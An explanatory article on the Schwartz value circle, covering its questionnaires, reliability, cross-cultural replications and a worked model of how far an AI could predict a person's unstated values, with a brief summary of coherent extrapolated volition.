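# Testing whether AI can extrapolate individual values with the Schwartz value circle

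## The value circle and the task of predicting unstated values

The Schwartz value circle is a model in cross-cultural psychology that arranges basic human values by how compatible they are. Shalom H. Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Compatible values, such as excitement and pleasure, are next to each other on the circle, while conflicting values, such as excitement and safety, are opposite each other. The European Social Survey, which interviews people across Europe every two years, has included a questionnaire based on the model since 2002.

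The circle is a claim about values in general, but it could also be used to predict what a particular person values. Someone who knows that a woman cares a great deal about novelty and very little about custom might guess how she feels about obedience without asking her. The makers of an AI system might claim that it can likewise infer values people haven't told it about, and the circle offers a possible way to test that claim. How good the test is depends on details of the theory and the questionnaires behind it.

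### Ten values and their order

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defined values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or group. "Transsituational" means that the goal carries over across situations. Security and independence are values by this definition, but thirst and a liking for blue ties are not. Schwartz derived ten values from three things that every society has to manage: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need for smooth interaction, which requires people to hold back impulses that would hurt others.

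The table lists the ten values in order, with the last value next to the first on the circle. The right-hand column gives the finer division that Schwartz and others introduced in 2012.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group | Refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status; control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance, resources |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement | Achievement |
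| Hedonism | Pleasure | Shared by self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change | Stimulation |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Thought, action |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence | Tolerance, concern, nature |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one knows | Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability |
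| Conformity | Restraint; not upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation | Interpersonal, rules |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious custom | Conservation | Tradition |
| Security | Safety and stability of society and self | Conservation | Societal, personal |

Of the four higher-order groups, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Tradition and conformity share one wedge of the original circle, with tradition further from the centre.

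The values are arranged in this order because pursuing one value has consequences for the others. Someone who puts personal success first will probably pass up chances to help people in need, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Accepting the customs of one's grandparents leaves less room for novelty and adventure, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Neighbouring values share a motive. Power and achievement, for example, both concern social superiority, and one promotion at work may serve both. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, give the example of defying authority, which expresses both self-direction and stimulation and goes against conformity.

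Values on opposite sides of the circle tend to conflict, but a person can still care deeply about both. A surgeon, for example, can be ambitious and kind in the same operation. The theory holds only that opposing values conflict often enough, over many everyday decisions, to affect people's priorities.

Schwartz also treats the circle as a continuum in which neighbouring values blend into one another. The borders between them are therefore a matter of convenience, and researchers can divide the circle into four, ten or nineteen parts. The nineteen-value version splits six of the ten values and adds two that were not separate before, face and humility. Face, the wish to protect one's public image, lies between power and security, and humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) recovered the full order from the pooled answers of 49 cultural groups.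 Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found that the questionnaire distinguishes the nineteen values among 9,590 Chinese participants.

The theory specifies the order of the values around the circle but not the distances between them. Drawings of the circle space the values evenly, but Schwartz and colleagues warn that two values directly across from each other in the picture need not be the pair in sharpest conflict. From the theory alone, one can predict that someone who loves excitement will tend to care more about pleasure than about safety, but predicting the size of that gap requires data.

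### The questionnaires

Schwartz's earliest instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 57 abstract values, such as equality or wealth, each with a short explanation. Respondents pick the values that matter most and least to them, then rate every value as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (supreme importance) to −1 (opposed to their values). According to Schwartz and Cieciuch, the survey worked less well with adolescents and people with less schooling.

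Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes a person in a sentence or two, without mentioning values, and asks respondents how much that person is like them. One item for power, paraphrased, describes someone who thinks it is important to be rich and wants a lot of money and expensive possessions. Respondents choose one of six answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Most researchers code these from 1 to 6, and a person's score for a value is the average over its items. Four of the six answers are on the "like me" side because people tend to agree that good things are important, so the scale has to distinguish degrees of agreement.

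Three versions of the PVQ recur in the research. The PVQ-40 measures the ten values with forty portraits. The PVQ-21, a shortened form for the European Social Survey, has three items for universalism and two for every other value. The PVQ-RR has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the nineteen values. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes twenty new gender-neutral items that replace the PVQ-21 in the European Social Survey from the 2025–26 round. Researchers cannot directly compare scores on the new items with the two decades of European results from the PVQ-21.

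Ratings raise a difficulty of their own, because people use answer scales differently. Some call nearly every portrait "like me"; others rarely go above the middle. Researchers usually deal with this by centring, which means subtracting a person's average rating from each of that person's value scores. Suppose that three people rate just four values:

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power | Average |
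|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, raw | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ana, centred | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben, raw | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben, centred | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Cara, raw | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Cara, centred | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Ben and Cara both rated benevolence 4, but it is Ben's highest value and Cara's lowest. Centring the ratings shows this difference, and also shows that Ben has exactly the same priorities as Ana but gives fewer high ratings. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) prefers relative scores because attitudes and behaviour depend on trade-offs between values.

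### Correlation and reliability

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that shows how closely two measurements are related across a group of people. At +1, a person's standing on one measurement determines their standing on the other. At 0, the two have no linear relationship. A negative correlation means that high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. Squaring the correlation gives the variance explained, the share of the differences between people in one measurement that the other accounts for. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents survey scales, reports a correlation of .32 between age and centred tradition scores in the 2012 European Social Survey, which covered 54,673 people in 29 countries. The square of .32 is about .10, so age accounts for about a tenth of the differences in how much people value tradition.

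In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) found that raw scores for the ten values in the same survey correlate between −.04 and .57, with an average of .27. Hardly any pair correlates negatively, although the theory sets many values against each other. This is because some people rate all the values higher than other people do, which raises every correlation. In raw data, opposing values therefore mostly have correlations near zero.

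Centring turns many of these correlations negative, partly through arithmetic. A person's centred scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value forces lower scores elsewhere. If ten values had equal spread and were uncorrelated, centring alone would produce an average correlation between them of −1/9, or about −.11. A mild negative correlation between two centred values is therefore no evidence of conflict. Centring can also undermine a test of prediction, because anyone who has nine of a person's ten centred scores can calculate the tenth without understanding values or the person. A fair test has to centre scores using only the answers the predictor is allowed to see.

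Centring may also remove a real difference between people. Borg and Bardi suggest that people who rate many values highly may be more guided by values than others are. In the survey data, people's average rating correlated .22 with their sense of having a direction in life. Security correlated .07 with that sense before centring and −.08 after it, so centring can change even the sign of a small correlation. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre at all. There is a good case for centring when the narrower aim is to learn a person's priorities, provided researchers don't mistake its side effects for findings.

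Every score also contains some error, because people misread items, hesitate between two answers, or interpret a portrait differently than its writer intended. Reliability is the share of a score's variation that does not come from such error. Researchers often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items for a value and with how strongly the answers to them correlate. For the ten values, Schwartz gives average alphas of .57 for the PVQ-21, .61 for the Schwartz Value Survey, .64 for the PVQ-40 and .77 for the PVQ-RR. By that estimate, more than two fifths of the variation in a typical PVQ-21 score is error.

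The PVQ-21's least reliable scale is tradition, for which GESIS reports an alpha of .40. One of its two items describes a modest person who avoids attention, and the other describes a person who follows family or religious customs. Many people fit only one of these descriptions, which is partly why the 2012 revision made humility a separate value. Low reliability on such a short questionnaire therefore reflects the decision to cover a broad idea with few questions, as well as careless answering. Alpha measures agreement between items at one sitting and does not show whether people would answer the same way a month later.

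Noise weakens every correlation that a researcher can observe. The standard formula is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the one score × reliability of the other).

For German respondents in the 2012 survey, GESIS estimated a correlation of .83 between benevolence and universalism, which are neighbours on the circle. The estimate came from a statistical model that separates error from the underlying values. The alphas for the two questionnaire scores were .51 and .46, so the expected correlation between the scores is about .40 (.83 multiplied by the square root of .51 × .46). Variance explained therefore falls from 69 per cent between the values to 16 per cent between the scores. A predictor that estimates one score from another has only this weaker relationship to use, however closely the person's two values are related.

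### Three meanings of "extrapolating a person's values"

Extrapolating a person's values means inferring the values they have not stated from what they have stated. The term covers at least three different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

The most modest version of the task is to predict withheld questionnaire answers. A researcher shows the predictor some of a person's PVQ ratings, withholds the rest, and compares the predictions with the ratings the person actually gave. The circle is directly relevant because it is a claim about how such ratings go together. A high rating for stimulation should raise the predicted rating for hedonism and lower the one for security. How much a good score means depends on how well a predictor could do by predicting the average answer for everyone.

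It is harder to predict choices in new, concrete situations, such as whether someone will take a job abroad, report a colleague or give up a Saturday to volunteer. The circle helps only indirectly here, by predicting a pattern of correlations. If an activity or attitude goes with one value, its correlations with the other values should fall step by step in both directions around the circle. Religiosity fits this pattern well, with its highest correlation at tradition and its lowest around hedonism and stimulation. But correlations can fit the pattern and still be very small. In the GESIS figures, how often people worked for a voluntary or charitable organisation correlated .06 with benevolence and −.07 with power. The theory predicts those signs, but benevolence explains less than half of one per cent of the variation in volunteering.

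One reason for the gap is that the questionnaires deliberately leave out context, and Schwartz notes that people's priorities in a specific setting, such as work or family, may vary around their general ones. Another is how people choose. Schwartz argued in 1994 that in most decisions people are only loosely aware that their values might contradict each other, and that they may avoid the conflict by noticing just one of the values at stake. For example, knowing that someone ranks benevolence above achievement will not help much in predicting what they do on an evening when it never occurs to them that a friend needs help.

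The most ambitious meaning comes from the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what goal to give an AI far more capable than humans. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", since he would choose box B if he knew the facts. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online explanation of the idea, lists three ways to extend a person's wishes: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge. Its example of self-knowledge is a campaigner against green shoes who believes the cause is kind, but would drop it on seeing how much of the motive was bitterness towards the people who wear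 them. "Coherent" refers to a further step, in which the AI acts on whatever humanity's extended wishes agree about. Predicting one individual's values involves only extending that person's wishes.

Yudkowsky named three ways that extrapolating a person's values could go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability in what the person would come to want, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. When one human extrapolates a friend's values, Yudkowsky advises going no further than the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision is final.

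The value circle has almost no bearing on this kind of extrapolation. A PVQ score describes how people see themselves at present. When Sommer and colleagues tested the new European items in interviews with 21 people in Germany, Ukrainian refugees among them asked whether to answer as the person they had been before the war or the person they had become, so the team added the word "now" to the instructions. The circle describes which priorities tend to occur together at one time, but not how new facts or a long argument would change them. A person who learned that box A was empty would not have to shift along the circle at all. A prediction of what Fred would think after years of reflection also can't be checked against his actual view, because he has not done that reflection. Researchers can partly check smaller extrapolations by supplying a missing fact and asking the person again. That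 would test a prediction about how one person responds to information, which can't be tested by looking at patterns among present-day ratings.

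## Studies of the circle across countries

Most of the evidence for the circle comes from surveys of many people at once. Since the late 1980s, researchers have given Schwartz's questionnaires to hundreds of samples, and in most places the values fall roughly in the predicted order. Single samples rarely match that order exactly, and the circle tends to be flatter in poorer countries.

### From correlations to a map

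A researcher takes the ratings from one sample and correlates every pair of values across the people in it, which gives 45 correlations for ten values. The researcher then uses multidimensional scaling, a statistical procedure that turns the correlations into distances on a flat map, with each value as a point. Pairs with high correlations are close together on the map, and pairs with low or negative correlations are far apart.

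Suppose stimulation correlates .4 with hedonism and −.2 with tradition, while hedonism and tradition correlate 0. The map then has stimulation and hedonism close together and tradition well away from both, but a little nearer to hedonism. With ten values, no arrangement will fit all 45 correlations exactly, so the program moves the points to make the mismatch as small as it can. A statistic called stress measures the remaining mismatch, with 0 for a perfect map. In the version of scaling that Schwartz used in 1994, only the rank order of the correlations matters, so the largest correlation should become the shortest distance, the second largest the second shortest, and so on.

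The researcher then has to interpret the map. Schwartz plotted each of the 56 items in his survey separately and looked for wedge-shaped regions, one for each value. He accepted a region if he had expected at least 70 per cent of the items in it to express that value. He compared the order of the wedges with the theory only after he had identified the regions.

This leaves room for judgement. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) complain that such maps have no objective standard of fit, and they cite work from 1998 showing that scaling is biased towards producing circles. The points' starting positions might also affect the map. Schwartz and colleagues started the points in the predicted circle for their 2012 maps, but they got very similar results when they calculated the starting positions from the data.

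Confirmatory factor analysis is a stricter method, in which the researcher specifies in advance which items reflect which underlying value. The program then estimates how the values correlate after accounting for item error, and reports how well the model fits the observed data. Researchers mostly use it to test whether neighbouring values are distinct. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz report in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* that maps had supported the theory with several questionnaires, but the first factor analyses of the PVQ-21 did not clearly separate the ten values. The questionnaire distinguishes only seven of them.

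Factor analysis of this kind doesn't test the order of the values. To test the order, a researcher has to add a circumplex model, which requires the correlation between two values to be lower the farther apart they are on the circle.

### The main replications

Schwartz based his 1994 article on 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 people in all, most of them schoolteachers or university students. Openness to change was opposite conservation in 96 samples, and self-enhancement was opposite self-transcendence in 94. All ten values, however, had their own regions in only 29 per cent of the samples. In another 39 per cent, eight did and the other two were mixed together.

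Schwartz measured how far each sample departed from the predicted order by counting "moves", the swaps between neighbouring values needed to restore that order. Ten samples needed no moves, and the median was 1.7. Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 orders, counting mirror images as the same, so chance is a poor explanation for so many samples being within two moves of the predicted order. Schwartz nevertheless concluded that the precise order is not universal, but is a reasonable approximation in the vast majority of samples. The match was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America.

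Many people, unlike teachers and students, are not used to rating abstract words. In *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values* (2001), Schwartz, Melech and colleagues therefore tried the new Portrait Values Questionnaire on representative samples of 3,210 South Africans and 5,867 Italians, and on 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. The values formed a structure similar to the predicted one in all three groups, so the circle is probably not a by-product of the original survey's format.

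The 2012 study that introduced the nineteen values covered 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. After Schwartz and colleagues dropped nine of their 57 items, they could distinguish all nineteen values using factor analysis. On the maps, at least 17 of the nineteen had their own regions in 80 per cent of the samples. But benevolence and universalism had swapped places in all 15 samples, with benevolence next to self-direction and universalism next to the conservation values.

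Schwartz and colleagues said they had no definitive explanation for the swap. They suggested that protecting nature had become a social norm and a response to threat, which would bring universalism closer to conformity and security. They also suggested that the new benevolence items, about being someone others can rely on, express a self-assurance closer to independence. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. The swap had also appeared, at least partly, in 58 per cent of 112 earlier samples that used the PVQ-40, so it was not peculiar to the new items.

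Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) ran the largest test of the nineteen values, collecting PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020. Their pooled map matched the predicted order, which had by then been revised to place benevolence next to self-direction, as in the 2012 maps. Because the data were new, the match is good evidence for the revised order, but it does not support the 1994 order. The values were unevenly spaced, clustering within the four higher-order groups. Societal security was nearer the centre than the other values because it correlated with universalism more than its place on the circle would suggest.

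A pooled map can hide differences between groups, so Schwartz and Cieciuch also compared each group's map with the pooled one. They counted a similarity coefficient above .90 as a match and one below .85 as a clear failure. The map's horizontal dimension, which separates concern for others and society from concern for oneself, matched in all 49 groups. The vertical dimension matched in 40 groups and clearly failed to match in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines.

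In this study, Schwartz and Cieciuch ran a separate factor analysis for each higher-order group of values, so the analyses tested whether neighbouring values are distinct but not whether opposite values conflict. Self-transcendence values were distinct nearly everywhere. The model for power and achievement missed at least one standard of fit in 27 of the 49 groups of respondents, until Schwartz and Cieciuch adjusted it for items with similar wording and other overlaps. The questionnaire passed the weaker tests of comparability between these groups but failed the strictest.

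Reliability varied a good deal from one value to another:

| Scores from the PVQ-RR | Average alpha across 49 groups | Groups with alpha above .60 |
|---|---|---|
| Four higher-order values | .84 | 49 |
| Nineteen values, average | .70 | At least 41, for 15 of the values |
| Self-direction of thought | .65 | 35 |
| Achievement | .60 | 27 |
| Personal security | .58 | 16 |
| Humility | .47 | 4 |

Humility correlates about equally with the higher-order groups on either side of it, and Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that no set of very similar items could capture it. Its alpha was only .47 in the Chinese sample that Wang and colleagues studied.

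Some of the irregularity in older studies probably came from the questionnaires. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite Ronald Fischer's analysis of 53 samples of teachers who took the original Schwartz Value Survey, in which the average similarity between each sample's map and the overall map was only .525. The figure for the ten values measured with the PVQ-RR was .953. Small samples may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues describe a reanalysis of six earlier Chinese samples, five of which fitted the circle rather poorly. The researchers who did that reanalysis then surveyed 10,652 Chinese students and found the circle, and they suspected that the earlier samples had been too small. In Wang and colleagues' own data the circle broadly appeared, but several of the nineteen values were out of place.

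### An uneven circle

Steinmetz and colleagues applied the stricter circumplex test to the circle. They collected 318 tables of correlations between the ten values, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. The tables differed too much to average, so the team sorted them into eight clusters with similar patterns and tested each cluster separately. The last column below is the model's estimate of the correlation between values exactly opposite each other on the circle, after allowing for measurement error.

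| Main contents of cluster | Tables | Statistical fit | Match to predicted order | Correlation of opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin European and Latin American students | 47 | Acceptable | Very good | −.11 |
| German-speaking and Nordic countries, European Social Survey | 50 | Acceptable | Good | −.20 |
| Latin European and English-speaking countries | 54 | Very good | Good | .04 |
| Nordic students | 36 | Not available | Good | −1.00 |
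| European studies outside the European Social Survey | 35 | Inadequate | Good | −.03 |
| English-speaking and Latin American countries, often with the older survey | 17 | Very good | Bad | .62 |
| Eastern Europe, European Social Survey | 43 | Inadequate | Very bad | .11 |
| No clear common feature | 36 | Inadequate | Very bad | .32 |

Only the top three clusters, which hold 151 of the 318 tables, did well on both counts. In the bottom two, the values formed two groups instead of a circle, with openness and self-enhancement values in one and conservation and self-transcendence values in the other. Seven of the eight tables from sub-Saharan Africa were in the last cluster.

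These proportions may not represent the world as a whole, because Steinmetz and colleagues obtained data from fewer than a quarter of the 392 studies that qualified. Most clusters were also still quite mixed internally, and geography only partly explained the sorting, since Eastern European samples also turned up in a cluster that matched the order well. But two clusters failed even though the test was lenient in one respect. Because the theory specifies only an order, Steinmetz and colleagues did not require the values to be evenly spaced or equally far from the centre.

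The circle can be divided in half in two further ways. The two clumps match the first, which separates values with a social focus (self-transcendence and conservation) from values with a personal focus (openness and self-enhancement). The second separates growth values (openness and self-transcendence) from self-protection values (conservation and self-enhancement). If people in a country differ a lot on social versus personal focus but hardly at all on growth versus self-protection, the circle flattens into an ellipse or, in the extreme case, a line.

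Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, measured how far this flattening goes. Using 98 national samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2008, they divided the variance in the 21 items among the social–personal axis, the growth–protection axis and acquiescence, the habit of giving much the same rating to everything. The social–personal axis accounted for between 10 and 29 per cent of the variance. The growth–protection axis accounted for 22 per cent in Austria in 2002 but 2 per cent in Turkey in 2008, and for less than 5 per cent in nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. A single item supplies 4.8 per cent of the total variance, so in some of these samples the growth–protection axis accounted for less variance than one item supplies.

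The size of the growth–protection axis correlated .76 with an index of economic and social development. Acquiescence is a possible explanation, because it was higher in less developed countries and could have masked real differences. But it is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the social–personal axis was no smaller in samples with more acquiescence. Strack and Dobewall concluded that the conflict between social and personal values is universal and the one between growth and protection is not. Their disagreement with Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz is partly about wording. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz had seen the same trend in 2011 and wrote that the circle fits "somewhat less well in less developed societies", although the opposition between growth and protection values in their data was closely tied to development, with a correlation of −.85.

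Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018) looked beyond Europe in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*. They combined data from 466,047 respondents in 376 samples from 104 countries, collected with three questionnaires. They centred the scores, correlated the four higher-order values within each sample and averaged the correlations.

| Pair of higher-order values | Position on the circle | Average correlation |
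|---|---|---|
| Openness and conservation | Opposite | −.73 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | Opposite | −.56 |
| Openness and self-transcendence | Neighbours (growth) | −.41 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | Neighbours (self-protection) | −.41 |
| Openness and self-enhancement | Neighbours (personal focus) | .09 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | Neighbours (social focus) | .08 |

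Surprisingly, neighbours in the middle rows correlate negatively. Much of this is a side effect of centring, which forces an average correlation of −.33 among four scores of equal spread. The six correlations in the table average −.32. The growth and self-protection pairs are therefore only a little below the average that centring produces, while the other two neighbouring pairs are well above it. When Rudnev and colleagues repeated the analysis without centring, almost every correlation became positive, even between opposites, but the ranking of the pairs stayed similar, which makes the ranking the more trustworthy finding.

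In richer countries, the correlations between neighbours were closer to zero. The growth pair was less negative and the social-focus pair was less positive, as one would expect if the ellipse were filling out into a circle. National income alone explained up to 40 per cent of the differences between samples. The correlations between the two opposite pairs were negative in all 376 samples and did not depend on income once Rudnev and colleagues allowed for schooling. So the weakness in poorer economies is specific to the contrast between growth and self-protection.

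The correlation between conservation and self-transcendence ranged from −.45 to .55 across samples. In some countries, people who value order and custom are more likely than average to prioritize other people's welfare, and in other countries they are less likely to. Predictions based on one average circle would therefore get the direction of this relationship wrong in some countries.

Schwartz argued in 1994 that much of the mixing between neighbouring values is random error. Development also seems to matter. In the 49-group study, a country's score on the Human Development Index correlated .48 with how well its vertical dimension matched the pooled map. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest this link arises because people in wealthier societies have more freedom to choose goals of growth and self-expression, whereas under scarcity it is less useful to distinguish one kind of self-interest from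 another.

Another possible objection is that the questionnaires work less well in poorer countries. Rudnev and colleagues, including Schwartz, think it highly implausible that the same measurement bias would recur with three instruments and many kinds of sample. That is a fair point, but the instruments are not very independent. All three ask for ratings, and the World Values Survey adapted its ten items from the European questionnaire. A habit of answering that is more common in poorer countries could affect all three, although centring should remove part of it. If Rudnev and colleagues are right, the differences in the shape of the circle are real differences in how people's values relate to each other, which is a difficulty for the theory.

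### How a clear circle can come from weak correlations

A map of this kind describes a population, and a single person's priorities may not follow the same pattern. It also doesn't show how strongly the values are related. Rudnev and colleagues point out that a given distance on the map can represent a positive or a negative correlation, depending on the other correlations in the set.

Two populations can produce the same map even when the correlations between values are much weaker in one of them. Suppose ten values are evenly spaced around a perfect circle. In one population, the correlations run from .40 between neighbours to −.50 between opposites. In a second, every correlation is a fifth as large, so they run from .08 to −.10. The rank order is identical, so a scaling program that uses only rank order will draw the same map for both. But a value explains 25 per cent of the variance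 in its opposite in the first population and 1 per cent in the second.

Large samples make even the weaker pattern easy to see. With 50,000 respondents, the typical random error in a correlation near zero is less than .005, so the program can reliably rank a correlation of .08 above one of .03. With 250 respondents, the error is about .06, and neighbouring values will often swap places by chance. A clean map from a huge survey may therefore reflect weak relationships that were measured precisely.

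Correlations between values vary widely. In the nine samples from 2012 that used the usual six-point scale, the correlations between the nineteen underlying values averaged .18, with a standard deviation of .23. It follows from these two figures that one value explained, on average, about 9 per cent of the variance in another, even with measurement error removed.

For predicting an individual's values, the strength of the correlation between opposite values matters more than the neatness of the circle. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is −.50, someone who is above average on one value has a 67 per cent chance of being below average on the opposite value. If the correlation is −.10, the chance is 53 per cent.

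## How far the circle alone can predict one person's values

Those odds come from knowing someone's score on a single opposite value. When a person has answered most of a questionnaire, a predictor can combine all of their answers. How much this helps depends on how strongly the circle shapes each score. We can calculate this relationship exactly in an idealised model, but the calculation is illustrative and not a result from any study.

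### An idealised circle

Suppose that ten values are exactly 36 degrees apart. Scores are in standard deviations from the average, so a person at +1 is higher than about 84 per cent of people. Every score has two parts. One comes from the person's position on the flat map, which takes two numbers, x and y. The other is unique to that value, and includes measurement error as well as real preferences that the circle misses, such as a love of adventure that someone caught from an older sister. For a value at angle θ, the model is

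score = h × (x cos θ + y sin θ) + √(1 − h²) × u

where u is the unique part. The numbers x, y and u are unrelated to one another, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The share of a score's variance that comes from the person's position is h². Any two values then correlate at h² times the cosine of the angle between them:

| Steps apart on the circle | Angle | Correlation if h² = 0.5 | Correlation if h² = 0.3 |
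|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 36° | .40 | .24 |
| 2 | 72° | .15 | .09 |
| 3 | 108° | −.15 | −.09 |
| 4 | 144° | −.40 | −.24 |
| 5 (opposites) | 180° | −.50 | −.30 |

Suppose a predictor knows only that Dana is one standard deviation above average on hedonism, and has to guess her score on stimulation, the next value on the circle. If h² is 0.5, the best guess is 0.40 standard deviations above average. The standard deviation of her likely scores around that guess is about 0.91, only slightly below the 1.00 it would be if the predictor knew nothing about her. The guess "above average" will be right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the hedonism score.

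With all nine other values, the predictor has nine noisy readings of Dana's position. To predict stimulation, it needs her position along one line, from the centre of the circle out towards stimulation. A value close to that line, at either end, is informative, while a value at right angles to it would be useless. Each reading counts in proportion to the square of its cosine. Over the whole circle, the ten squared cosines add up to 5. Stimulation itself accounts for 1 of that, which leaves 4 for the other nine values. Each reading has a signal-to-noise ratio of h²/(1 − h²), so the nine together have a ratio of

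S = 4h² / (1 − h²).

They recover a share S/(1 + S) of the variation in position along the line, and position accounts for h² of the score. The variance explained, or R², is therefore

R² = h² × S / (1 + S).

If h² is 0.5, then S is 4 and R² is 0.40. If h² is 0.3, S is about 1.7 and R² is 0.19. Adding more values could never raise R² above h², because even knowing Dana's position exactly would not help predict the part of her score that is unique to stimulation.

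Now suppose Dana is one standard deviation above average on hedonism and self-direction, one below on conformity, tradition and security, and average on the other four values. This is about as clear a profile as the circle allows. With h² at 0.5, the model predicts +0.85 for stimulation and an 86 per cent chance that she is above average. With h² at 0.3, the chance is 77 per cent. Most people's profiles are less clear, so over a whole population, a predictor with all nine scores would place people on the correct side of the average 72 per cent of the time with h² at 0.5 and 64 per cent with h² at 0.3.

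### What published correlations imply

The model's answer depends on h², which has to come from data. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, printed a suitable though imperfect table. About 200 Israeli students completed both the PVQ and the older Schwartz Value Survey, and the table shows how each PVQ score correlates with each score from the other survey, after adjustment for people's average ratings. Averaging the correlations by distance around the circle gives:

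| Steps apart | Average correlation between the two questionnaires |
|---|---|
| 0 (the same value) | .57 |
| 1 | .20 |
| 2 | .02 |
| 3 | −.10 |
| 4 | −.26 |
| 5 | −.31 |

The averages fall at every step, as the theory requires. An h² of about 0.28 best fits the bottom five rows, and the formula then gives an R² of 0.17. On this estimate, someone who knew nine of a student's values could explain about a sixth of the variance in the tenth, and would place the student on the correct side of the average 63 or 64 per cent of the time.

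The estimate is rough because the students are a small and fairly uniform group, and the ten values are not evenly spaced in practice. Schwartz also left out the correlations within each questionnaire, which a direct calculation of R² would need. These correlations could be somewhat higher, since a person answers all the questions on a form in the same format and mood.

Even so, the top row makes an h² of 0.5 look optimistic. Two measures of the same value correlate at .57, so for a typical value, students' scores on one questionnaire explain about a third (.57²) of the variance in their scores on the other. If the model is roughly right, about 28 per cent of the variance in a score comes from position on the circle, a similar share is specific to the value but common to both questionnaires, and the remaining 43 per cent or so comes from error or the wording of one questionnaire's items.

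### Giving each person a place on the circle

A predictor could go further and reduce a person to a single direction on the circle. Huismans and van Schuur (2010), in *Taking Advantage of the Circular Structure of Human Values*, tried this with 267 first-year students. They gave each value a 1 if the student rated it at or above the group's average and a 0 if not. They then found the longest run of zeros around the circle and took the middle of the remaining ones as the student's direction. If two runs of zeros tied for longest, they used the longest run of ones instead.

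They could assign a direction to 92 per cent of the students and found this encouraging. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules give a direction to 920 of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten zeros and ones. Tossing a coin for each value would therefore produce a direction about 90 per cent of the time.

Their second result is more persuasive. A student's direction explained 18 per cent of the variance in religiosity, which rose and fell around the circle as the theory predicts. For comparison, among Schwartz's Israeli students, the tradition score alone had a .48 correlation with religiosity, explaining 23 per cent of the variance. So a single direction kept much of the relevant information, at least for a trait that the theory ties closely to one part of the circle.

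Other researchers have asked whether one person's ratings rise and fall around the circle as the theory predicts. Rudnev and colleagues cite Gollan and Witte, who found in 2014 that the circular model fitted the profiles of more than 70 per cent of European respondents quite well, though less well in Southern and Eastern Europe. They also cite a 2017 study by Borg, Bardi and Schwartz, which found that the circle organised the priorities of almost every individual in several British, American and Iranian samples. These findings support the theory, but they don't measure how well anyone could predict a withheld answer. People agree a good deal about which values matter most, and their shared ranking runs roughly from benevolence and universalism on one side of the circle down to power on the other, so even someone who gave average answers would have a profile that fits the circle fairly well.

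### The population average and two kinds of correlation

An AI system first has to predict a person's values better than that shared ranking does. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared average ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54. In all three sets, benevolence came first, self-direction and universalism took the next two places, and power came last. Each nation's ten averages correlated about .9 with the averages of the other nations. The clearest exceptions were the black African samples, where people rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did much the same.

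Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the ranking reflects what groups need to survive. Families can't function without cooperation, so parents teach benevolence early and often. Groups also need people who solve problems, which favours self-direction, but they have less reason to encourage the pursuit of power. Schwartz and Bardi consider this account plausible but say no definitive answer exists. The ranking is useful as a baseline whatever its cause.

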